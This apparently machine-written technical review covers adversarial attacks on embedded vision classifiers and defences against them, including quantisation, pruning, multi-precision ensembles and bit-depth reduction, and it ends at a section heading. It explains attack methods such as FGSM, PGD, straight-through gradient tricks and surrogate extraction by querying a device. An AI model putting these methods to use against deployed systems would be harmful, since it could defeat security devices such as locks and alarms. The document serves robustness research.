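# Defending embedded vision models against adversarial perturbations: input preprocessing, regularisation and runtime monitoring

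## Adversarial perturbations and embedded vision hardware

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, a change too faint for a person to notice can make a model label a photograph of a cat as a truck. An input with such a perturbation is called an adversarial example. Computer scientists have studied the problem in neural networks since about 2013 and have published many defences, but stronger attacks later broke most of them.

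Embedded vision models run on the device that holds the camera, not on a remote server. Typical products are parking monitors, industrial sensors and doorbells that detect people. Such devices have little memory or energy to spare for a defence. Many are also hard or impossible to update after sale (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking TinyML*), so a weakness found later may stay for the life of the product. The standard defences clean the image before the model receives it, train the model to react less to small changes, or watch the system while it runs.

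### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. A 32 × 32 image has 3,072 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. A classifier passes the list through layers of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps in between. This produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

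Most classifiers also turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become 67%, 24% and 9%. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model is on one image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the image shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck.

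The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, giving how fast the loss rises or falls as that number increases. Training computes the slopes for the model's weights (its adjustable internal numbers) and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the slopes for the image's pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

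Without a limit on the change, an attacker could swap in a different picture, so researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. An altered version of a correctly classified image is an adversarial example if the model's top-scoring class is now wrong, the distance from the original is at most ε, and every pixel value is still in the valid range.

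Distance can be measured with the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The most common budget for small colour images is 8/255 in L∞, which lets the attacker change each of the image's 3,072 values by up to 8 steps out of 255. Changing every value by the full 8 steps gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Attacks that use stickers, patches or projected light have different limits, because they change some pixels a lot and leave the rest alone.

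Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified images. Robust accuracy is accuracy on images that a particular attack has perturbed within a set budget, so a robust accuracy figure means little without the attack and budget it was measured under.

### One step or many

The simplest attack that uses the gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

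x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, so every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model. On a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with ε = 0.1, it made a network misclassify 87% of the images and assign the wrong labels an average probability of 97%.

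FGSM trusts the slopes at the original image all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, puts the image back within the budget. For an L∞ budget the projection is plain clipping. Take a pixel value of 100, a budget of 8 and steps of 2. Four upward steps bring the value to 108, and a fifth leaves it there. If the slope changes sign along the way, the value comes back down. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a thorough tester repeats it from several.

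Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and tested it at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under single-step FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the model's robustness by about ten percentage points compared with 20-step PGD.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It combines two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, another gradient-based attack (FAB), and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores. Of more than 50 published models tested, all but two had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers had reported.

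### Why small changes add up

A model with no layers at all shows where the damage comes from. Let the score be w·x, meaning that each input is multiplied by its own weight and the results are summed. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. To get the largest change within an L∞ budget, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative one by ε. Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the total is

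ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 3,072 inputs, an average |w| of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the worst-case shift in the score is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96, which multiplies the odds of a class in a softmax by 2.6. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts the score by only about 0.017 if every weight has size 0.01, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. A 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 values, so the worst-case shift would be 8.7 with the same average weight, though models with more inputs often have smaller weights.

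Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on real data with logistic regression, a linear model for which FGSM is exactly the worst case. Their model classified handwritten 3s and 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, since designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train.

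That last step is open to dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart usually lie in different linear regions of a deep network, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The linear sum still explains how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it describes the inside of a deep network poorly, which is a good reason for PGD to recompute the gradient at every step.

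### What the attacker knows

*David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024), a study of attacks and defences on microcontroller-sized models, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its architecture and weights. A grey-box attacker can submit images and read the probability of each class. A black-box attacker sees only the final label. The black-box case is often the realistic one on the smallest devices, since their only visible output may be a pin whose voltage goes high when the camera detects a person.

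In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot compute gradients on the target model computes them on another model, the surrogate, hoping that the resulting perturbation will also fool the target. Transfer attacks tend to be weaker than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues tested a network that kept 50.0% accuracy under a direct 7-step PGD attack. It kept 64.2% when they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they used a copy given only ordinary training.

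*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence "has been completely specified", by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the agreed threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, testing starts again.

The definition matters because a defence can stop an attack without removing any adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it happens when the model's gradients no longer guide the attacker. Croce and Hein show that when a model's scores are very large, the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't change the model's decisions, but it made the attack work again on one published CIFAR-10 model. A cleaning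 step with no usable gradient also makes a model look more robust than it is, because the attacker can run the step normally in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function in the backward pass.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Almost all of the original papers had included some form of adaptive attack, but many had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated, so a good AutoAttack result is limited evidence of robustness. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

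### Where on the device an attacker can act

The sensor captures an image of the scene and sends it along a data line to the chip, where the model's output controls something such as a lock or an alarm. An attacker can change the scene with a printed pattern without access to the device, but has to get close to the sensor to interfere with it. An attacker who opens the case can bypass the sensor and feed chosen pixels into the data line, which gives them the exact control over every pixel value that FGSM and PGD assume.

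A stolen copy of the model is even more useful, because the attacker can then work on a desktop computer without time pressure. An attacker can read the model from the firmware or, as Huckelberry and colleagues did, approximate it by querying it. They used a small circuit that imitated the camera to send 50,000 images to a model on a microcontroller, recorded the labels, and trained a surrogate on the labelled images. The surrogate agreed with the target on about five images out of six. PGD examples computed on the surrogate at ε = 8/255 cut the target's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. They estimated that the queries take half an hour on the fastest of three boards and 3.4 hours on the slowest.

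The 50,000 images came from the target's own training set, which gives the attacker an advantage. An attacker who had to collect similar images would probably end up with a worse copy. On a second task, deciding whether a person is in view, the more effective of the two attacks reduced accuracy only from 86.1% to 73.4%.

There is less research on defending such devices than on attacking them. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers on models that run on the device. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but the review matched no defence paper to these attacks. This overstates the gap somewhat, since Costa and Pinto tested six defences on microcontroller models in 2024.

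### From microcontrollers to accelerators

A microcontroller is a cheap, low-power chip with a small processor and its own memory. Arm's Cortex-M family is the most familiar design for embedded vision. Microcontrollers typically have a single core, flash memory for the program and the model's weights, and a smaller amount of RAM for intermediate results. They lack the memory-management hardware that Linux needs. According to MLCommons, the non-profit consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, typical devices in this class run at 10 to 250 MHz and use less than 50 milliwatts during inference (running a trained model on new data).

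Embedded devices run vision models slowly. *Edge Impulse* (2022), a paper on a development platform for such devices, timed two small vision models, each in two versions, on three inexpensive boards. Even the faster version on each board took between 0.66 and 2.2 seconds to decide whether a 96 × 96 image contained a person, and between 0.19 and 0.55 seconds to classify a 32 × 32 image.

Newer chips add a neural accelerator, a block of circuits that performs many multiplications at once. In *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs*, Millar, Huang and colleagues (2025) set the processors to 100 MHz and ran the same networks on chips with and without an accelerator. The table below gives their figures for four chips, and its last column shows the energy used to process one 32 × 32 image on a network that needs about 38 million multiply-and-add operations.

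| Chip | Accelerator speed (billion operations per second) | Flash | RAM | Power | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32H7A3 | none | 2 MB | 1.4 MB | about 55 mW | about 17 mJ |
| NXP MCXN947 | 4.8 | 2 MB | 512 KB | 23–37 mW | 0.5 mJ |
| Analog Devices MAX78000 | 30 | 512 KB | 512 KB for the accelerator, 128 KB for the processor | 11–80 mW | 0.8 mJ |
| Himax HX6538 | 512 | 16 MB | 2 MB plus 512 KB | 89 mW when idle | 1.2 mJ |

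At these figures, the plain microcontroller needs about 0.3 seconds per image, while the NXP and MAX78000 chips finish in under 30 milliseconds. Among the accelerators, advertised speed predicts actual speed poorly. The Himax chip has 17 times the nominal speed of the MAX78000 but was only about twice as fast from start to finish. The MAX78000 spent six times as long moving data as computing, so a defence that must move a second network or a layer's outputs in and out of it would add to its slowest stage.

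Small Linux boards are the next step up from these chips. The Milk-V Duo, with 64 MB of memory, ran each of the same networks in under a millisecond once its accelerator had started up. At the high end are modules such as NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, which Daws (2026), in *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1*, describes running multi-step AI agents. The term "edge device" covers all of these, so a claim that a defence "runs at the edge" should name the chip.

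### Int-8 quantisation

Developers normally train a model with 32-bit floating-point numbers and then convert it to 8-bit integers (int-8) for the device. This conversion, called quantisation, cuts the storage for the weights to about a quarter and suits the arithmetic that small chips do best. Every accelerator that Millar and colleagues tested supports int-8, and some support only int-8.

The conversion uses two constants, a scale S and a zero-point Z:

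q = round(r / S) + Z

where r is the real number and q the integer that replaces it. Suppose that a layer's outputs lie between −1.00 and 1.55. The integers from −128 to 127 have to cover a span of 2.55 in 255 steps, so S is 0.01. The zero-point is the integer that stands for the real number 0. Zero lies 100 steps above the bottom of the range, so Z is −28. The value 0.537 then becomes round(53.7) − 28 = 26. Converting back gives (26 + 28) × 0.01 = 0.54, an error of 0.003.

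Rounding does not remove a perturbation from the input. Camera pixels are already 8-bit numbers, and if the first layer uses a scale of 1/255, a change of 8/255 becomes a change of exactly 8. Costa and Pinto found that rounding further inside the network can damp or amplify a perturbation, depending on its size. Rounding also turns smooth functions into step functions, whose gradient is zero between steps, so attackers usually compute gradients on a floating-point version of the network and transfer the resulting perturbation to the rounded one.

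Conversion also affects testing, because the model on the device differs slightly from the one the developer trained. Simpson (2026), in *Bringing ExecuTorch to Arm Cortex-M CPUs*, describes a tool that takes models from PyTorch, a widely used training framework, to Cortex-M chips without changing the file format. Previously, developers had to convert between frameworks and track down the resulting numerical mismatches. The tool removes that source of error, but rounding errors remain, so developers still need to measure robust accuracy on the int-8 model itself.

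### The MLPerf Tiny vision tasks

Studies of defences on small hardware need common models, and most of the comparable studies take theirs from MLPerf Tiny. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) introduced this benchmark, and two of its tasks use images.

The first task is to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The reference model is a 96 KB cut-down ResNet, a common type of image network, and a valid entry must reach 85% accuracy. The second, Visual Wake Words, is to detect whether a 96 × 96 image contains a person. Its reference model is a 325 KB narrow version of MobileNet, a network designed for phones. It reaches about 86% accuracy, and the benchmark requires 80%. Both accuracy targets are unchanged in version 1.3, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*.

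The benchmark measures clean accuracy, speed and, optionally, energy, but has no adversarial test. Researchers who report robust accuracy on these models add the attacks themselves and choose their own budgets and test images, so their results are hard to compare.

### Where the defences sit

Input preprocessing blurs, compresses or rebuilds each frame between the data line and the model to try to remove the perturbation. It uses time and RAM on every frame, attacked or not. MLPerf Tiny leaves preprocessing out of its measurements, so a benchmark score would not reflect this overhead.

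Developers apply sensitivity regularisation and adversarial training before the device ships. The first penalises the model during training for changing its output when the input changes slightly, and the second trains it on adversarial examples. Both change the values of the weights but not their number, so the finished model uses the same memory and time per frame as an undefended one. Both also make training longer and often reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

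A runtime monitor runs alongside the model and reads the image, the model's internal activations or its output scores. It must flag a suspected attack before a lock or siren acts on the model's output. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign frames it flags by mistake, largely determines whether people leave it switched on. At one frame per second, a rate of 1% means 864 false alarms a day.

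## How quantisation and pruning affect robustness

Developers compress models to fit small devices anyway, so if compression also made models harder to fool, it would be a defence that needs no extra memory or time. Published results conflict, partly because researchers ran different attacks. Converting a model to int8 makes several attacks fail, but adversarial examples for the converted model still exist, and an attacker can find them using a floating-point copy.

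### What rounding does to a perturbation

Suppose a layer rounds its outputs to the nearest 0.1, so that 0.52 becomes 0.5. If a perturbation raises the output by 0.02, to 0.54, the layer still stores 0.5, and rounding has removed the perturbation. If it raises the output by 0.04, to 0.56, the layer stores 0.6, and rounding has increased the change from 0.04 to 0.1.

Rounding erases some small changes and enlarges others, but over many values these two effects roughly cancel. If an output is equally likely to lie anywhere within a rounding step of 0.1, a perturbation that raises it by 0.02 has a 20% chance of moving it into the next step, which adds 0.1. The average change is therefore 0.02, the same as without rounding. Adversarial perturbations work by adding up thousands of small changes, so rounding inside the network makes the total noisier but, on average, no smaller.

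Camera pixels are a special case because their values already sit in the middle of a quantisation step, so converting the image back to 8 bits removes any change smaller than half a step. Attacks that spread tiny fractional changes over the whole image therefore lose much of their effect. But a floating-point model that receives 8-bit images from a camera has the same advantage.

Much coarser rounding of the input has a larger effect. *TREND* (2020) reports that PGD examples and another standard type of adversarial example rarely transferred to CIFAR-10 models whose inputs had only 1 or 2 bits per value. With 2 bits, a pixel can take four values: 0, 85, 170 or 255. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 cannot move a pixel of 100 to a different level, but can raise a pixel of 125 enough that it rounds to 170 instead of 85. Only about one in five brightness values is close enough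 to a rounding threshold for this to happen. For those pixels, rounding turns a change of 8 or less into a change of 85, and an attacker who knows the thresholds can concentrate on them. Rounding this coarse is also more like preprocessing the image than compressing the model.

### Why gradients fail on a staircase

The output of a rounded layer, plotted against any one input, looks like a staircase. The gradient is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps, as Huckelberry and colleagues explain, and this causes gradient masking.

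Rounding in low-bit networks interferes with the gradients used for both training and attacks. Developers train these networks with a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding in the backward pass. An attacker with access to the model can use the same method.

An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate the gradient instead. The zeroth-order optimisation attack (ZOO) raises and lowers one pixel value by a small amount h and compares the results:

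slope ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here f is a quantity computed from the model's scores, eᵢ picks out pixel value i, and h is 0.0001. If neither adding nor subtracting h moves any value to a new quantisation step, the two results are equal and the estimated slope is zero. If one of them moves a value to a new step and f jumps by 0.004, the estimate is 0.004 / 0.0002 = 20, which is very steep for a change that hardly matters.

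### Networks with one to four bits

The clearest demonstration of masking comes from Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*. They trained networks at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. In some networks they rounded only the weights, and in others both the weights and the activations (the outputs one layer passes to the next).

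They ran five attacks. FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start, follow the gradient within an L∞ budget of about 8/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) also uses gradients, but searches for the smallest L2 change that causes a wrong label. ZOO and SPSA use only the model's scores. SPSA estimates the gradient by changing all the pixels at once in random directions, which suits functions with many small jumps. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each network classified correctly.

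| Network | No attack | FGSM | BIM | C&W | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 89 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 88 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 73 |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 87 | 19 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 83 |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 79 | 66 | 66 | 11 | 16 | 56 |
| 1-bit weights only | 88 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The 2-bit network kept 83% accuracy under ZOO but 0% under SPSA, which had the same access to the model, so testing with ZOO alone would have greatly overstated its robustness. On the 1-bit network, SPSA was also far more effective than BIM, even though BIM had access to the model's weights. When an attack with less information beats one with more, the usual explanation is that the gradients are misleading.

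The last row shows that the steps come from rounding the activations. Rounding only the weights gave no protection against any of the five attacks, even at a single bit, because a network with fixed, coarse weights still responds smoothly to its input. The fully 1-bit network kept somewhat more accuracy than the others under the strongest attacks, but it lost ten percentage points on clean images.

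### Int-8 models for microcontrollers

Few products use 1-bit networks. Costa and Pinto tested the formats microcontrollers normally run. They used the two MLPerf Tiny vision tasks and a third, recognising coffee plant diseases from 1,747 photographs in four classes. For each task they trained a float-32 model and converted it to int-16 and int-8 for TensorFlow Lite Micro, a standard software library for running models on microcontrollers. The conversion lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on every task.

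The study ran ten attacks on the undefended models: six white-box, two grey-box and two black-box. It then tested six defences against the more effective attacks. Four of the defences change the training and two clean the input. Exact gradients could not be computed on the converted models, so the study computed the white-box attacks on the float-32 model, rounded the resulting images and transferred them to the converted models. It ran the other four attacks both directly on each version and by transfer. It tuned the attack settings on the float-32 model and reused them on the others, so no attack was adapted to int-8.

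The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly under nine of these attack variants. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA use only the model's final label to search for a nearby image that the model labels differently. DeepFool uses gradients to move an image just past the nearest decision boundary, where the model's label changes.

| Attack | Float-32, attacked directly | Int-8, attacked directly | Int-8, examples from float-32 |
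|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
| Square Attack, L2 | 47.3 | 67.8 | 56.3 |
| Square Attack, L∞ | 6.1 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
| Boundary Attack | 7.7 | 6.5 | 69.7 |
| GeoDA | 11.0 | 13.0 | 66.2 |
| DeepFool | 6.6 | – | 78.4 |
| C&W, L2 | 0.0 | – | 75.7 |
| C&W, L∞ | 0.0 | – | 5.6 |
| AutoAttack | 7.1 | – | 9.8 |

The L∞ version of Square Attack, with a budget of just under 4/255, reduced the int-8 model's accuracy to 82.3% when run on it directly, only five points below the clean figure. Examples generated by the same attack on the float-32 model reduced the int-8 model's accuracy to 29.9%. Direct attacks are normally stronger than transferred ones, so this reversal is good evidence of masking.

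A likely reason is that the model's scores are too coarse. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error. If probabilities come in steps of 1/256, 99.7% and 99.9% become the same value, so a change that small does not register as progress. The int-16 model's result fits this explanation, since its steps are much finer and the direct attack cut its accuracy to 16.4%. ZOO was even less effective against the int-8 model and left every CIFAR-10 image unchanged.

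Converting the models to int-8 gave little protection against AutoAttack. With a perturbation budget of only 0.004, about one step out of 255, adversarial examples generated on the float-32 CIFAR-10 model reduced its accuracy to 7.1% and the int-8 model's to 9.8%. On Visual Wake Words, the int-8 model's accuracy fell to 2.2%. A developer who tested the int-8 CIFAR-10 model only with direct grey-box attacks would have measured accuracy between 68% and 88%.

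DeepFool and the L2 version of C&W transferred badly, which could be mistaken for robustness. Both attacks search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so their examples lie barely past the decision boundary, where a slight numerical difference can undo them. By Costa and Pinto's figures, DeepFool changed each pixel value by about a quarter of one 8-bit step on average, so rounding the image probably erased many of the changes. An attacker can avoid this by pushing examples further past the boundary. The L∞ version of C&W changed each value by slightly more than one step and reduced accuracy to 5.6%.

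### Does int-8 move the decision boundary?

The black-box Boundary Attack fooled the int-8 and float-32 CIFAR-10 models about equally often, but its average L2 change was 1.38 on int-8 and 0.19 on float-32. Costa and Pinto infer that lower precision moves the decision boundary further from the average image, so an attacker has to make larger changes. They also cite a geometric model by Gorsline and colleagues that predicts this for lower weight precision.

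The same paper's AutoAttack result makes a large shift in the decision boundary unlikely. Changing each of 3,072 values by at most 0.004 gives a total change with an L2 norm of no more than 0.22. Changes of that size fooled the int-8 model on most of the images it had classified correctly, so for those images the boundary was no more than 0.22 away. The distance may have grown a little, but the Boundary Attack's average of 1.38 mostly reflects its failure to find these nearby examples.

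Their gradient estimates for the CIFAR-10 models are also hard to interpret. They calculated these from small differences in output and found that 70% of the components were zero for float-32, 73% for int-16 and 88% for int-8. The rise at int-8 fits the masking explanation, but float-32 has no comparable steps, so something other than quantisation must account for most of the zeros.

They then converted the quantised models back to floating point and compared their gradient directions with those of the original models. The cosine similarity was 0.99 for the coffee models but 0.00 for CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, which would mean the gradients were perpendicular. In that case, following one model's gradient should have had little effect on the other model, yet AutoAttack examples transferred almost completely. The similarity was also 0.00 with int-16 quantisation, which changes the weights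 very little. This measurement therefore seems a poor basis for an argument for robustness.

On Visual Wake Words, the Boundary Attack and GeoDA failed against every version of the model, including float-32. AutoAttack's 2.2% result shows that the int-8 model was easy to fool, so the other two attacks failed because of their design or setup, not because the model was robust.

### Attacks through a stolen copy

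For their transfer attacks, Costa and Pinto assume that the attacker has the original float-32 model. Huckelberry and colleagues trained surrogates using only the device's labels, so masking did not prevent the attack. On CIFAR-10, their PGD examples reduced the int-8 model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, and their FGSM examples reduced it to 50.0%. The surrogates were standard networks pretrained on a large public image collection, so the attacker did not need to know the target's design.

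Huckelberry and colleagues' results do not support their claim that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. The same PGD attack cut the floating-point model's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%. After the attack, the two models' scores differed by 22 of the 1,000 test images, which is about what chance alone could produce. They also write that the adversarial examples "transfer equally well" to both versions. The comparison varied the number format but not the chip, so it could not have shown a weakness in any particular hardware.

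The argument depends on a comparison in which the surrogate attack did much better than ZOO and Square Attack on the int-8 CIFAR-10 model, but worse than both on the floating-point model. Huckelberry and colleagues took the figures for those two attacks from Costa and Pinto, who had trained their own models and used different perturbation budgets. The surrogate attack could change each pixel value by 8/255, twice the limit for the L∞ version of Square Attack. The L2 version had no fixed limit per pixel and changed some values by as much as 0.22. A fairer reading is that the surrogate attack works about equally well on both formats, and that masking weakens the other attacks on int-8. Even so, a device that hides its scores and runs an int-8 model is open to the surrogate attack.

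The attack was much weaker on Visual Wake Words, where the int-8 model kept at least 73.4% accuracy. Weak surrogates seem to explain this better than Huckelberry and colleagues' suggestion that a two-class task has a simpler boundary, which is harder to cross with a small change. Their surrogates reached only 70–72% accuracy, against 85.6% for the target, after training on about half as many images. When Costa and Pinto had the exact float-32 counterpart of a similar two-class model, one-eighth of the budget was enough to bring int-8 accuracy close to zero.

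### Studies that find quantised models more robust

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers trained a small network for handwritten digits and a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, each at 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 bits. They then attacked each network directly with five methods:

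- FGSM
- JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels first
- a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern added to every image
- the L2 version of C&W
- the Boundary Attack

C&W and the Boundary Attack still had high success rates on the quantised networks, but all five attacks generally needed larger perturbations. The researchers conclude that quantisation offers "some degree of robustness".

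That result is compatible with masking. A successful perturbation shows only that an adversarial example exists at that distance, and the attack may have missed a closer one, as happened with the Boundary Attack on int-8. The study did not use PGD, AutoAttack or SPSA. The result does show that an attacker restricted to the study's direct attacks would have to distort the image more, which could matter if a person or a monitor checks the images.

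Earlier reports of robustness relied on narrower tests. According to Bernhard and colleagues, Galloway and colleagues found 1-bit networks robust in tests that used only handwritten digits and a randomised form of rounding, which can itself disrupt gradient attacks. In *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2018), Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues measured transfer with three gradient-based attacks: BIM, DeepFool and an iterative form of the fast gradient method. Costa and Pinto report that they saw defensive behaviour at 8 bits and below.

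Costa and Pinto also describe conflicting findings on quantisation. Duncan and colleagues found that quantised networks were more robust, at least to small perturbations, while Lin and colleagues, who developed the Defensive Quantization training method, found them more vulnerable. Costa and Pinto attribute the conflict to differences in the target hardware and rounding scheme. The choice of attack probably matters too, since Bernhard and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues used only white-box FGSM.

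The other main argument that quantisation improves robustness is that attacks transfer poorly between bit-widths. Bernhard and colleagues found that FGSM, BIM and SPSA examples transferred badly between their networks, whose gradients were close to perpendicular. But they had trained each network separately, and attacks also weaken between separately trained networks of the same precision, as Mądry and colleagues showed with their robust CIFAR-10 network. The difference in bit-width may therefore explain only part of the poor transfer. A product developer usually trains one model and converts it, as Costa and Pinto did, and in their tests the stronger attacks transferred almost completely. Anyone who obtains the floating-point original, or a similar model such as a public reference model with the same weights, has most of what they need to attack the converted model.

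### Pruning and clustering

Pruning shrinks a model by setting its least useful weights to zero. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues could remove about 85% of the weights from their digit and CIFAR-10 networks without losing clean accuracy, according to the review in *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*. Clustering sorts the weights into groups and gives every weight in a group the same value. With 16 shared values, the device stores a 4-bit index for each weight instead of a 32-bit number.

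Neither method rounds the activations, so the output still changes smoothly with the input and gradient attacks should work as usual. Bernhard and colleagues' results for weight-only quantisation support this for clustering. All five of their attacks worked on a network with 1-bit weights, which is in effect a clustered network with two shared values.

There is little direct evidence on how combining compression methods affects robustness. *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, compares quantisation, pruning and clustering, alone and together. The researchers used FGSM and PGD to perturb both the training and test images. Compression generally reduced robustness, though some methods may have helped against small perturbations. Combining methods reduced robustness no more than using one alone.

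These models were trained on adversarial examples, so the study mainly shows how compression affects the robustness gained from that training. It does not show whether pruning makes an ordinary model easier or harder to fool. However, the result is more useful to a developer who plans to use adversarial training. Robust accuracy measured before compression may overstate the robust accuracy of the deployed model, but adding a second compression method does not necessarily reduce it further.

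### Running several precisions at once

If adversarial examples transfer badly between precisions, a device could run several versions of a model and act only when they agree. Bernhard and colleagues tried this with a floating-point network and its fully quantised versions at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. On CIFAR-10, the system answered only if at least four of the five networks agreed. It answered on 87% of clean images and was right on 90% of those.

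When attacked with examples computed on the floating-point network, the system rejected or correctly classified 60% of the C&W examples, but only 44% of the BIM examples and 41% of the SPSA examples. The rest produced confident wrong answers. On house numbers, the system rejected or correctly classified at least 80% of the examples from each of the three attacks.

The system needs considerable memory and computation for a microcontroller. Its five networks take about 42 bits for each weight position, compared with 8 for a single int-8 model, and the device has to run all five on every frame. Leaving out the floating-point network would cut the storage to about 10 bits, but the device would still have to run four networks per frame. The system also gives no answer on 13% of clean images, which might be acceptable for a doorbell but not for a door lock. Bernhard and colleagues accept that it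 is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the models and can therefore look for a perturbation that fools enough of them at once.

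## Image transformations applied before the model

An image transformation changes each frame between the camera and the model. If g is the transformation and f the model, the device computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x) for a frame x. A useful g disrupts the perturbation but leaves the objects in the frame recognisable. Most of the transformations below need no training and fit on a microcontroller. They protect well against many attacks computed on the model alone, but poorly when the attack is computed on the transformation and the model together.

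### Bit-depth reduction

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few evenly spaced levels. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, use

g(x) = round( x · (2ⁱ − 1) ) / (2ⁱ − 1)

Three bits give 8 grey levels, so the step between levels is 1/7 of the pixel range, or about 36.4 on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a perturbation raises every pixel by 8/255, which is 22% of a step. If the pixel values are evenly spread, 22% of them cross to the next level and the rest stay at their original level. Each pixel that crosses moves by 36.4, and 22% of 36.4 is 8, so the average shift is unchanged, as with rounding inside the network.

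However, rounding changes the pattern of the perturbation. The attacker chose a direction of change for every pixel, but after rounding, about one pixel in five carries a change four and a half times as large as the original, and the rest carry none. This often returns an adversarial example to the correct class, especially if it had only just crossed the decision boundary.

Images of handwritten digits are an exception, because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white. With 1 bit per pixel and a cutoff of 0.5, a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 stays at the same level after a change of 0.3. On MNIST, the standard set of digits, a 1-bit filter raised accuracy under the L∞ version of the C&W attack from 0% to 100%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.3%. Such results are weak evidence for how well the filter would work on photographs, whose pixel values are much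 more evenly spread.

Bit-depth reduction takes almost no computation. A table of 256 bytes can hold the rounded version of every possible pixel value, so a 96 × 96 colour image needs 27,648 table look-ups and no second copy of the image. Costa and Pinto point out that a bit shift can also reduce the bit depth. On CIFAR-10, 5-bit colour lowered the clean accuracy of Xu and colleagues' model from 94.8% to 94.6%, and 4-bit colour lowered it to 93.1%.

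### Median filters and other smoothing

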